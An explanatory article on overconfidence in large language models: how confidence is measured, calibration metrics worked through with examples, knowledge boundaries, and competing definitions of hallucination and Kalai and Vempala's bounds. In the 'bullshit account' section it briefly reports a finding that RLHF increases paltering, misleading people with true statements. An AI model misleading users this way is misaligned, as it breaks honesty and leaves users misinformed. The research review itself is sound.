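# Overconfidence in large language models and how it differs from hallucination

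## Confidence, calibration and the limits of what a model knows

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting how a given text continues. An assistant may name the capital of France and the year a village library opened in the same even tone, although the first answer is almost certainly right and the second may be little more than a guess. Researchers call a model overconfident when it answers with more certainty than its accuracy on similar questions warrants. Overconfidence often accompanies hallucination, in which a model generates plausible content that has no support in the facts, but it is a separate fault because it concerns the certainty with which the model answers rather than what the answer says.

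Overconfidence on a set of answers is the model's mean confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. Calculating the share correct requires only an answer key. Confidence is harder to measure because it shows up in several places in a model's workings and output, and the measurements often differ.

### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. Because of the random draws, the same question can get different answers.

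Two stages of training produce these probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that define it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

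### Internal and stated confidence

Internal confidence is what researchers can measure from the model's computation or from repeated sampling. The most direct measure is the probability of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of the whole string is their product, about 0.08. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers usually average the token probabilities instead. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, which here is 0.43. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean, which here is 0.63. Even with this simple measure, the choice of mean can change the result by 20 percentage points.

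Token probabilities also mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. A model may give almost no probability to any city but Paris and still split its probability between "Paris", "Paris, France" and "It is Paris". Checking whether several sampled replies agree in meaning avoids this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, draw five replies to a question, use a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and compute the "semantic entropy" of the groups, which is low when the replies agree. Researchers can also estimate confidence from the activations, the intermediate values that pass through the network's layers. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) takes its confidence score from the middle layers as the model generates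 the first token of its reply.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its output, either as a number such as 90% or in words such as "probably". Most users have access only to this kind because, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out, most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. Numbers are easy to score, but someone has to decide what percentage "probably" stands for, and a flat assertion has no marker of confidence, so the reader infers certainty from its tone. Two measures fall between internal and stated confidence. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and P(IK) is the probability it assigns to being able to answer the question.

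When a model says it is 90% confident, that figure is itself generated text, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the probabilities behind the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence in 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. When they averaged each kind for each combination of task, model and prompt, the averages correlated moderately, at 0.48. But users need a reliable signal on individual questions, where the mean correlation was only 0.135. Part of the reason is that both scores bunch near the top of the scale in instruction-tuned models, so very different questions get nearly the same value. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

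Researchers disagree about why a model's stated confidence differs from its token probabilities. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, suggested that a model has no access to the probabilities behind its answer when it puts its confidence into words. This is plausible, since the chosen token is added to the text but its probability is not. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in one model, Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted both the stated and the token-based score, each well beyond what the other score could explain. This suggests that each score captures only part of the information in those activations, and that each misses a different part. The two scores may also measure different things. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks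 Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence predicts whether a model will later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right, while token probabilities track correctness more closely.

Neither kind of confidence behaves quite as a probability should. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds up the confidence that models give to each of four mutually exclusive options, which should total 100%. When each option appeared as the model's own answer, the average total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how the confidence was elicited.

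Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) finds that models which write out their reasoning before answering are more confident in the option they choose, especially when it is wrong. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had already given, kept the correctness labels, and changed only the text in front of the answer. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 pairings of model and dataset, the models looked underconfident in 18 with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. This is a strong reason to distrust a claim about "the model's confidence" that leaves out how the researchers obtained it.

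### Calibration and how researchers measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, 60% of those at 60%, and so on.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in psychology in defining overconfidence over a set of questions as mean confidence minus accuracy. A model that gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

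Expected calibration error (ECE) breaks the comparison down by level of confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins, typically ten of equal width, find the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and average the differences in proportion to the number of answers per bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

All ten answers here fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.30. Because ECE uses absolute values, it measures the size of the error but not its direction. Suppose a model is overconfident by 20 points on half of a test and underconfident by 20 points on the other half. If the two halves fall into different bins, the ECE is 0.20, even though the model's average confidence over the whole test equals its accuracy.

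The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Each of the six correct answers contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the four wrong answers contributes (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, so the mean over the ten answers is 0.33.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. All ten answers have the same confidence, so every pair ties. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random confidence scores.

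If the model instead states 60% each time, the gap disappears and the Brier score falls to 0.24. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because a constant cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The model is now perfectly calibrated on this set, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. To do that, its confidence has to be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct, as in the last two rows of the table, where the model is more confident in a group of five answers with four correct than in a group of five with two correct.

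| Confidence stated in the ten answers | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% in all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% in the better five, 40% in the worse five | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% in the better five, 85% in the worse five | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The model in the last row is overconfident, but its confidence is still useful. It overstates its chances of being right by 30 points, as in the first row, yet it ranks its answers as well as the calibrated model above it, and a simple rescaling would correct the numbers. Rescaling a constant 90% to 60% also closes the gap, but no rescaling of a constant can raise the AUROC above 0.5. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being wrong, if one reports ECE and the other AUROC.

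The choice of context also affects which measure of confidence ranks answers better. When Kim and Kang moved from the bare question to the original prompt, the average AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better measure changed by more than statistical noise could explain.

### The knowledge boundary

Overconfidence does the most harm at the limits of a model's knowledge. The knowledge boundary separates the questions a model answers correctly and reliably from those it does not. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the knowledge a model has stored from the knowledge people can show it has.

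The survey treats a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A model succeeds on a pair if it assigns the correct answer a probability above some threshold. If it succeeds on every wording that testers try, the knowledge lies within the outward boundary. If it would succeed on at least one possible wording, the knowledge lies within the parametric boundary, meaning that the weights contain it. Prompt-sensitive knowledge, which the model has stored but produces only in response to some wordings, lies between these two boundaries. Facts that people know but the model has not stored lie beyond the parametric boundary, and facts that nobody knows lie beyond the universal boundary. Testers can directly observe only the outward boundary. They can't try every wording, so failing to extract a fact never quite proves that the model lacks it.

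The threshold is also a choice. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, the fact is inside the boundary at a threshold of 0.5 and outside it at 0.6, though the model is the same. Sorting facts into known and unknown is convenient for scoring, but the underlying probabilities are continuous. *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (2026) notes that existing studies nonetheless reduce a model's knowledge to two states, "know" and "don't know".

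Whether a model can answer a question can depend on the wording. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a paraphrase can make an answerable question unanswerable while the underlying fact stays the same. Ni and colleagues found an example when they asked a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT about celebrities and their parents in both directions. The model was right 58% of the time when asked to name a celebrity's mother or father, but only 13% of the time when asked to name a child of that parent. (Some of the drop may come from grading, if the answer key lists only one of several children.) The model also became more cautious, marking 56% of its answers to the second kind of question as uncertain, compared with 23% for the first, but it still marked the other 44% as certain. Its accuracy fell more than its confidence, which is usually what happens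 when a model is overconfident about questions beyond its knowledge.

Retrieval also changes which questions a model can answer. Many assistants now search the web or a document store and add what they find to the model's context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) formalises the probability of an answer as an average over the retrieved documents, weighted by how likely the system is to retrieve each one. A good document can supply a fact that the model's weights never held. However, the 2024 survey collects studies in which false or irrelevant context led models to miss questions they could otherwise answer.

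Even the training cutoff, the date after which a model has seen no text, is only a rough guide to how recent its knowledge is. The survey cites work finding that Llama 2 tended to answer from data of around 2019, although its training text ran to 2022. This is probably because people keep writing about any given year for years afterwards, so the training text has little about the final months before the cutoff.

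### Three senses of overconfidence in people

Psychologists studied overconfidence long before language models existed, and they used the word for three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is an unwarranted belief that one did better than others, as when she thinks she came top of a class in which half the students beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. The standard test is to ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

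On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this by imperfect information. Someone who expects about five out of ten and scores two will tend to guess a little above two, because she has only a rough sense of how she did and relies partly on what she expected. She knows even less about how everyone else did, so her guess about them stays closer to five.

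Most studies of language models elicit a confidence for each answer and compare it with accuracy. Moore and Healy's objection to this design in human research applies fully here. Someone who is too sure that a particular answer is right is both overestimating their performance and being overprecise, so researchers cannot separate the two using these data. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to apply explanations from human psychology to models, though it hardly matters to a user deciding whether to trust one answer.

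A few experiments isolate one sense of overconfidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested overestimation by giving three 2024 models ten questions at a time and asking how many they had got right. GPT-4o's calibration error was about 5 points on high-school biology, where it answered 95% of the questions correctly, and 32 points on expert-level physics, where it answered 41% correctly.

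*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small, inexpensive models for overprecision by asking them for ranges around order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty made almost no difference. Its ranges contained 63% of the answers when the prompt asked for 90% certainty and 64% when it asked for 99%.

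Overplacement has received the least attention. Xu and colleagues studied it by having models estimate scores in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Confidence rose for the expert and fell for the layman, while accuracy barely changed. They report this as overplacement "towards" the expert, but their formula subtracts the model's error about itself from its error about the other, which reverses Moore and Healy's order. Under Moore and Healy's definition, a model that rates an imaginary expert too far above itself is underplacing itself. The same model also answers in every role, so the experiment has no other test-taker to compare it with.

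## How overconfidence differs from hallucination

Hallucination concerns what an answer says, while overconfidence concerns whether the model is more certain of the answer than its record on similar questions justifies. Researchers can detect a hallucination by comparing the answer with the facts or with a source, but to detect overconfidence they also need a measure of the model's certainty and its results on other questions. The distinction is harder to maintain because researchers define "hallucination" in several ways, and some of their definitions include certainty.

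### Missing support and plausible falsehoods

In psychology, a hallucination is the perception of something that isn't there. Researchers on text generation borrowed the word for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text, such as an article the system had to summarise (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*). An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that nobody can verify from it.

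A chat assistant often has no source text, so Huang and colleagues propose a broader scheme. Factuality hallucinations conflict with the facts or can't be verified against them. Their examples include the claims that Thomas Edison invented the telephone and that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own reasoning. In one example, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?", and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true but counts as a hallucination because it doesn't follow the instruction. High confidence in the reply would be justified, but confidence isn't a criterion for either category.

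*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Its mathematical analysis counts a plausible response as an error if it contains at least one plausible falsehood, and as valid otherwise, regardless of how certain it sounds. The paper's opening sentence refers to "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", but "overconfident" probably describes the typical hallucination rather than forming part of the definition. The paper also uses the phrase "overconfident hallucinations" when discussing post-training, and the adjective would be redundant if every hallucination were overconfident.

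Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative definition of hallucination as content that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their main result covers both definitions because they assume that the training data contain no errors, so a false statement can't be grounded in them. Without that assumption, the two definitions cover different statements. A model can repeat a mistake from its training data, which is false but grounded, or make a lucky guess, which is true but ungrounded.

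### Definitions that include confidence

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, object that "hallucination" lumps together errors with different causes. They study a subset called confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of bad training data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

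This definition implies low internal confidence, which on the sampling measure means that answers change from sample to sample. Each answer may still sound certain, so a typical confabulation combines low internal confidence with high stated confidence. The term is already used a little more loosely. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without enough knowledge to support the answer, which seems to cover a guess that turns out to be right.

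In their position paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define hallucinations as confident errors, meaning incorrect information that a model delivers "without appropriate qualification". If the model hedges the same error appropriately, they call it a hypothesis.

### The bullshit account

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* for dropping the word "hallucination". They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true.

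"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that because language models are built to predict the next word, their goal, in so far as they have one, is to produce text that resembles human writing. Hicks and his colleagues take hallucinating to mean blamelessly uttering falsehoods because of misleading input, and they argue that both hallucinating and lying require some concern for the truth. Since a language model has no such concern, they call its output soft bullshit, meaning speech or text produced without concern for truth but without intent to mislead anyone about that attitude. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit, which does require an intent to mislead. That would depend on the model having intentions, perhaps because of how its designers built it. They think the label matters because "hallucination" gives policymakers the idea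 of a system that describes what it "sees" and sometimes misperceives.

Frankfurt's account of bullshit applies to true statements as well as false ones. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the paper, quotes his remark that bullshit "need not be false". The account is therefore a poor way to sort answers, because a model's correct answer about the capital of France and its invented birthday for a stranger are bullshit in the same sense. It also doesn't establish how certain an answer will sound, since a system with no concern for truth could hedge every sentence.

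The premise that models are indifferent to truth is also open to dispute. *The Polite Liar* (2025) classes a process as bullshit if it rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy. By that definition, the more a model's training rewards accuracy, the less the model qualifies. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index" and reports that RLHF correlates with higher indifference. If training can raise indifference, then indifference comes in degrees and doesn't follow simply from predicting the next word. The same paper finds that RLHF increases paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering needn't involve a false claim or unwarranted certainty, so it differs from both hallucination and overconfidence.

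### Four answers to a question about a birthday

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it invented three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The required format did not allow the model to mark a date as uncertain, but under these instructions giving any date amounted to a claim to know it.

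Suppose a user asks for the birthday of an obscure botanist who was born on 14 October. In the first three rows of the table, her birthday is not in the training data, so the model picks a date more or less at random, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In the last row, a reference book in the training data misprinted the date as 4 October, and the model repeats the misprint every time.

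| Answer | Plausible falsehood? | Ungrounded in training data? | Wrong and arbitrary? | Confident error? | Overconfident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented date, stated flatly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented date, marked as a guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flat guess that happens to be right | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Flat error copied from a mistaken source | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends on how reliable such sources are |

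"She was born on 7 March" is a hallucination by every definition in the table, and it is also overconfident. A reader who takes the sentence at face value might give it a 95% chance of being true, but answers of this kind are right less than 0.3% of the time. Most people who complain about hallucination have this combination in mind, which helps explain why people confuse the two ideas.

If the model instead writes "I don't know her birthday, but if I had to guess, 7 March", the date has no more support than before. It is still a hallucination if the definition concerns truth or grounding, but Yona and colleagues would call it a hypothesis. The answer isn't overconfident, whereas "She was probably born on 7 March" would be badly overconfident, because "probably" suggests better than even odds. An accurate hedge would sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that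 Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A plain "I don't know" is more useful here, since nobody can do much with a date that is almost certainly wrong.

The unhedged guess of 14 October is overconfident even though it is true, just as betting at even odds that a die will land on six is a bad bet even when it wins. The guess is also a hallucination under the grounding definition, because nothing in the training data supports the date. It is not one under definitions that require a plausible falsehood or a confident error, and it is not a confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues define the term, because they require the answer to be wrong. A test that only checks dates against an answer key would mark the guess correct and miss the problem.

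The definitions split differently on the copied misprint. It is a hallucination if the word means a plausible falsehood or a confident error, but not if it means a claim that isn't grounded in the training data. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors of this kind because they aren't arbitrary. Of the four answers, the misprint is the closest to what Hicks and colleagues mean by hallucinating, since misleading input caused it. Whether it is overconfident depends on how often the model is right when it repeats a date from a source like this. If such dates are right 98% of the time and the flat statement conveys about 98% certainty, the misprint is one of the expected 2% and the answer is not overconfident. If the model learned its dates from careless genealogy websites and is right only 60% of the time, the same sentence is overconfident. Under the grounding definition, a misprint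 copied from a reliable source is neither a hallucination nor overconfident, but it misleads the user as much as the invented date does.

### What a single answer can show

A calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so one such error can't show that a model is miscalibrated. A single error does show miscalibration if the model claimed complete certainty. Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A single dry day doesn't discredit a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Checking the forecaster requires looking at all the days with that forecast.

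Even a few errors together can be evidence of miscalibration. The model in the earlier example, which made four errors in ten answers at 90% confidence, is probably miscalibrated, because a calibrated model would make four or more errors on ten unrelated questions only about 1.3% of the time.

A single answer can still be overconfident if the model's certainty exceeds its accuracy on similar questions, but it can be hard to decide which questions are similar. Suppose a model gets 90% of the birthdays users ask for right, because most users ask about famous people, but only 2% of the birthdays of obscure botanists. Then 90% confidence in a botanist's birthday matches the model's accuracy on birthdays overall but far exceeds its accuracy on obscure botanists. The narrower group is the better choice here because the botanist's obscurity is evident before anyone checks the answer. But the group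 can't be narrowed indefinitely. If it contains only this one answer, the model's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so any wrong answer given with confidence above zero is overconfident, and the term means little more than "wrong".

Yona and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing an answer's wording with the model's internal confidence instead of its record. They ask the model the same question repeatedly and define confidence in an answer as one minus the share of samples that contradict it. They define the answer's decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give it on the basis of the wording alone, which they estimate with another language model. An answer is faithful to the extent that the two numbers agree:

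faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

For a reply with several claims, Yona and colleagues average the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence over the claims. If eight out of ten samples contradict "7 March", internal confidence is 0.2. If the flat wording has a decisiveness of 0.95, the gap is 0.75 and faithfulness is only 0.25. When scores are averaged evenly across levels of internal confidence, a model whose wording had no connection to its confidence would score 0.5. They report that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

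An advantage of this method is that it can assess each answer without an answer key, but it measures faithfulness rather than overconfidence. If a model has learned its dates from websites that are right 60% of the time, and repeats each date in every sample, its unhedged answers are almost perfectly faithful because they match its consistency. They are also overconfident by nearly 40 points, because only about 60% of them are correct.

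### The case for treating hallucination as confident error

Yona and colleagues redefine hallucination for a practical reason. If every error is a hallucination, a model without access to outside sources can avoid hallucinating only by declining to answer whenever it might be wrong. It would then withhold many correct answers too, unless its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In the studies they review, the AUROC of confidence on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

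A simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, shows how many correct answers a model can lose when it withholds answers to reduce errors. The confidence scores are almost perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of only 0.71. To bring errors down to 5% of all questions, the simulated model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it goes from 75 right and 25 wrong to about 36 right and 5 wrong, with the other 59 unanswered. Roughly one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss of correct answers is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. The exact losses also depend on the shape of the simulated scores, but large losses are hard to avoid at the lower AUROCs.

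A model can hedge instead of abstaining or answering flatly. Suppose it has 60% confidence in each of a set of answers and is right 60% of the time. If it abstains on the whole set, users lose the correct 60%. If it answers flatly, it misleads them about the other 40%. If it gives the answers and marks them as uncertain, users keep the useful ones and know to check them. Hedging doesn't change the hallucination rate under the plausible-falsehood definition, so a developer who measures success by that rate has no reason to teach a model to hedge. Under the confident-error definition, hedging lowers the rate. This definition also fits how users are harmed, since a guess that is clearly marked as a guess is much less likely to mislead them.

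This approach has drawbacks. A fabricated legal precedent is still a fabrication after the words "I believe", and a lawyer still has to spend time looking for it. The definition also depends heavily on the word "appropriate". Without it, a model could eliminate its hallucinations by adding "I may be wrong" to every reply. Yona and colleagues reject such uniform hedging because it carries no information about any particular answer, but this means that anyone counting hallucinations must first decide how much certainty each answer deserved.

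Even on this definition, hallucination and overconfidence differ. The lucky guess is overconfident without being an error, and a confident error such as the misprint copied from a reliable book needn't be overconfident. Yona and colleagues describe cases like the misprint in two ways. In their introduction they call errors of which the model is genuinely confident "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. Later they write that a confident error is still a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one". The second description seems to follow from their definition, and it means that a model could express its uncertainty perfectly faithfully and still hallucinate. Using the plausible-falsehood definition, Kalai and colleagues prove a related result, that even a calibrated base model will produce some hallucinations.

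*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists overconfidence about unknown subjects as one cause of factuality hallucinations, alongside outdated knowledge and gaps in specialist knowledge. This is reasonable if it means a more cautious model would have declined to answer. But overconfidence is a poor explanation of why the answer itself is false, because caution wouldn't give the model the right date. It also doesn't account for cases where the model invents a date but marks it as a guess, since the model isn't overconfident then.

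The argument for redefinition would be weaker if researchers found a much better signal of truth inside models, because abstention would then remove most errors while withholding few correct answers. Yona and colleagues accept that the search is worthwhile, but they doubt that such a signal exists for the whole range of obscure facts. That is an empirical question, and the answer affects how useful hedging is compared with abstention, but not the difference between an unsupported claim and an unwarranted degree of certainty. Since all four birthday answers can occur, it is clearer to use separate words for the two faults and to keep "confident error" for answers that are both certain and false.

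### How the distinction affects remedies

Training a model on the botanist's real birthday removes the invented date. Adding facts in this way also reduces measured overconfidence, even if the model gets no better at judging its own answers. A model that states 95% confidence in everything is overconfident by 35 points when it is right 60% of the time, and by 15 points when it is right 80% of the time. The gap will widen again on a harder set of questions. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains on factual questions have come from added knowledge rather than from a better ability to tell known from unknown. They point to 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the models with fewer errors also withheld many correct answers. Those results don't cover models released since.

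Retrieval also addresses content. A search may find the correct birthday, or it may find a page with the misprint and cause the model to copy it. If it finds nothing, the model has to guess or admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring of tests still rewards a guess in this situation, because it gives no credit for "I don't know". Search also doesn't help much with errors that don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and finding it requires no document.

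Yona and colleagues add that a model with retrieval has to make new decisions that depend on how certain it is. It has to decide whether a question needs a search, and what to do when a retrieved page conflicts with what it learned in training. A system that searches every time can score well on accuracy without being able to make these decisions, and the weakness appears only when the search fails or returns something unexpected.

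Hedging and abstention change how certain a model sounds without changing what it knows. If the model invents a date, hedging marks it as a guess and abstention withholds it. Neither does much about a misprinted date copied from the training data, because the model gives the same answer every time and has no internal sign that it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method also doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Someone has to correct the training data or check the date against an independent source. A hedge can also help by telling the user why the model is uncertain. Yona and colleagues contrast "I do not recall X" with "It depends on what you meant by X". The user should consult a reference book in the first case and clarify the question in the second.

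The definition of hallucination also determines whether an improvement shows up in a test. Suppose two models give identical answers to 100 questions, 60 right and 40 wrong. The first states them all without qualification. The second marks 30 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones as guesses. Both are 60% accurate and produce 40 plausible falsehoods, but the first makes 40 confident errors and the second makes 10. A reported fall in a model's "hallucination rate" could therefore mean that it has learned more facts, that it answers fewer questions, or that it gives the same wrong answers with less certainty.

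## Mathematical arguments for why models guess with confidence

A model can state a wrong answer with confidence even when its probabilities are sound. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a base model with well-calibrated probabilities will still invent some facts. With two co-authors, they later extended the proof to other kinds of error and added an argument about post-training, that most tests reward a model for guessing.

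### Facts that appear only once

The first proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of addition and apply them to new numbers, but it can't work out what a stranger had for lunch from a rule. The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, each document contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true.

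The training text is only a sample of its source, so some of the source's facts will be missing from it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often these missing facts would appear in further text from the source, by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the sample by the size of the sample. If the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

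Kalai and colleagues gave this example in 2025: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. A model that accurately predicts text from the same source as the training data has to assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays absent from that data, because new ones turn up about that often. It can't distinguish the right dates from the wrong ones, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

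A model can memorise a birthday from a single mention, and the proof allows for this, so the birthdays that appear once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The number of one-off facts matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data.

In general, with at least 99% probability over possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − corrections

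The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones, but they aren't always negligible. In the 2025 version, the correction for sampling noise is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on birthdays, it lowers the guaranteed rate from 20% to under 8% with a million examples, and to about 18% with 100 million.

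The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set. The relationship itself has some experimental support. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, says that a study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between hallucination, one-off facts and calibration.

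### Calibrated probabilities and flat statements

In these proofs, calibration refers to the probabilities of texts, not to stated confidence. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability also occur about that often in ordinary text. They apply the definition to pieces of information because calibration on individual tokens guarantees very little. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated on tokens but mostly produced gibberish.

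If an obscure botanist's birthday is missing from the training data, assigning each date a probability of 1/365 is a good forecast. The software then picks one date at random, and the model's answer states it without qualification. The answer is badly overconfident even though the model's internal confidence is accurate.

The bound also implies that a base model that never makes errors about unseen facts is miscalibrated in this sense. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unseen birthday would predict ordinary text less accurately but be a better assistant. Kalai and colleagues conclude that models made for users should be poorly calibrated as predictors of text. Such a model's stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated, so this is not an argument against teaching models to report accurate percentages.

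They also warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but always reports 0% has an error of 100%.

### From judging texts to writing them

The 2025 paper reaches the bound by a more general route. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and they compare writing a text with judging one. The judging task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", is to label each text as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the distribution behind the training data, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

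Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The theorem then connects the two error rates:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own texts exceed the cut-off and how often texts from the training distribution do.

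The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half the test. With 364 possible errors, each one is 1/728 of the test. If the model mislabels one of them as valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/364, which is more than twice the error's share of the test.

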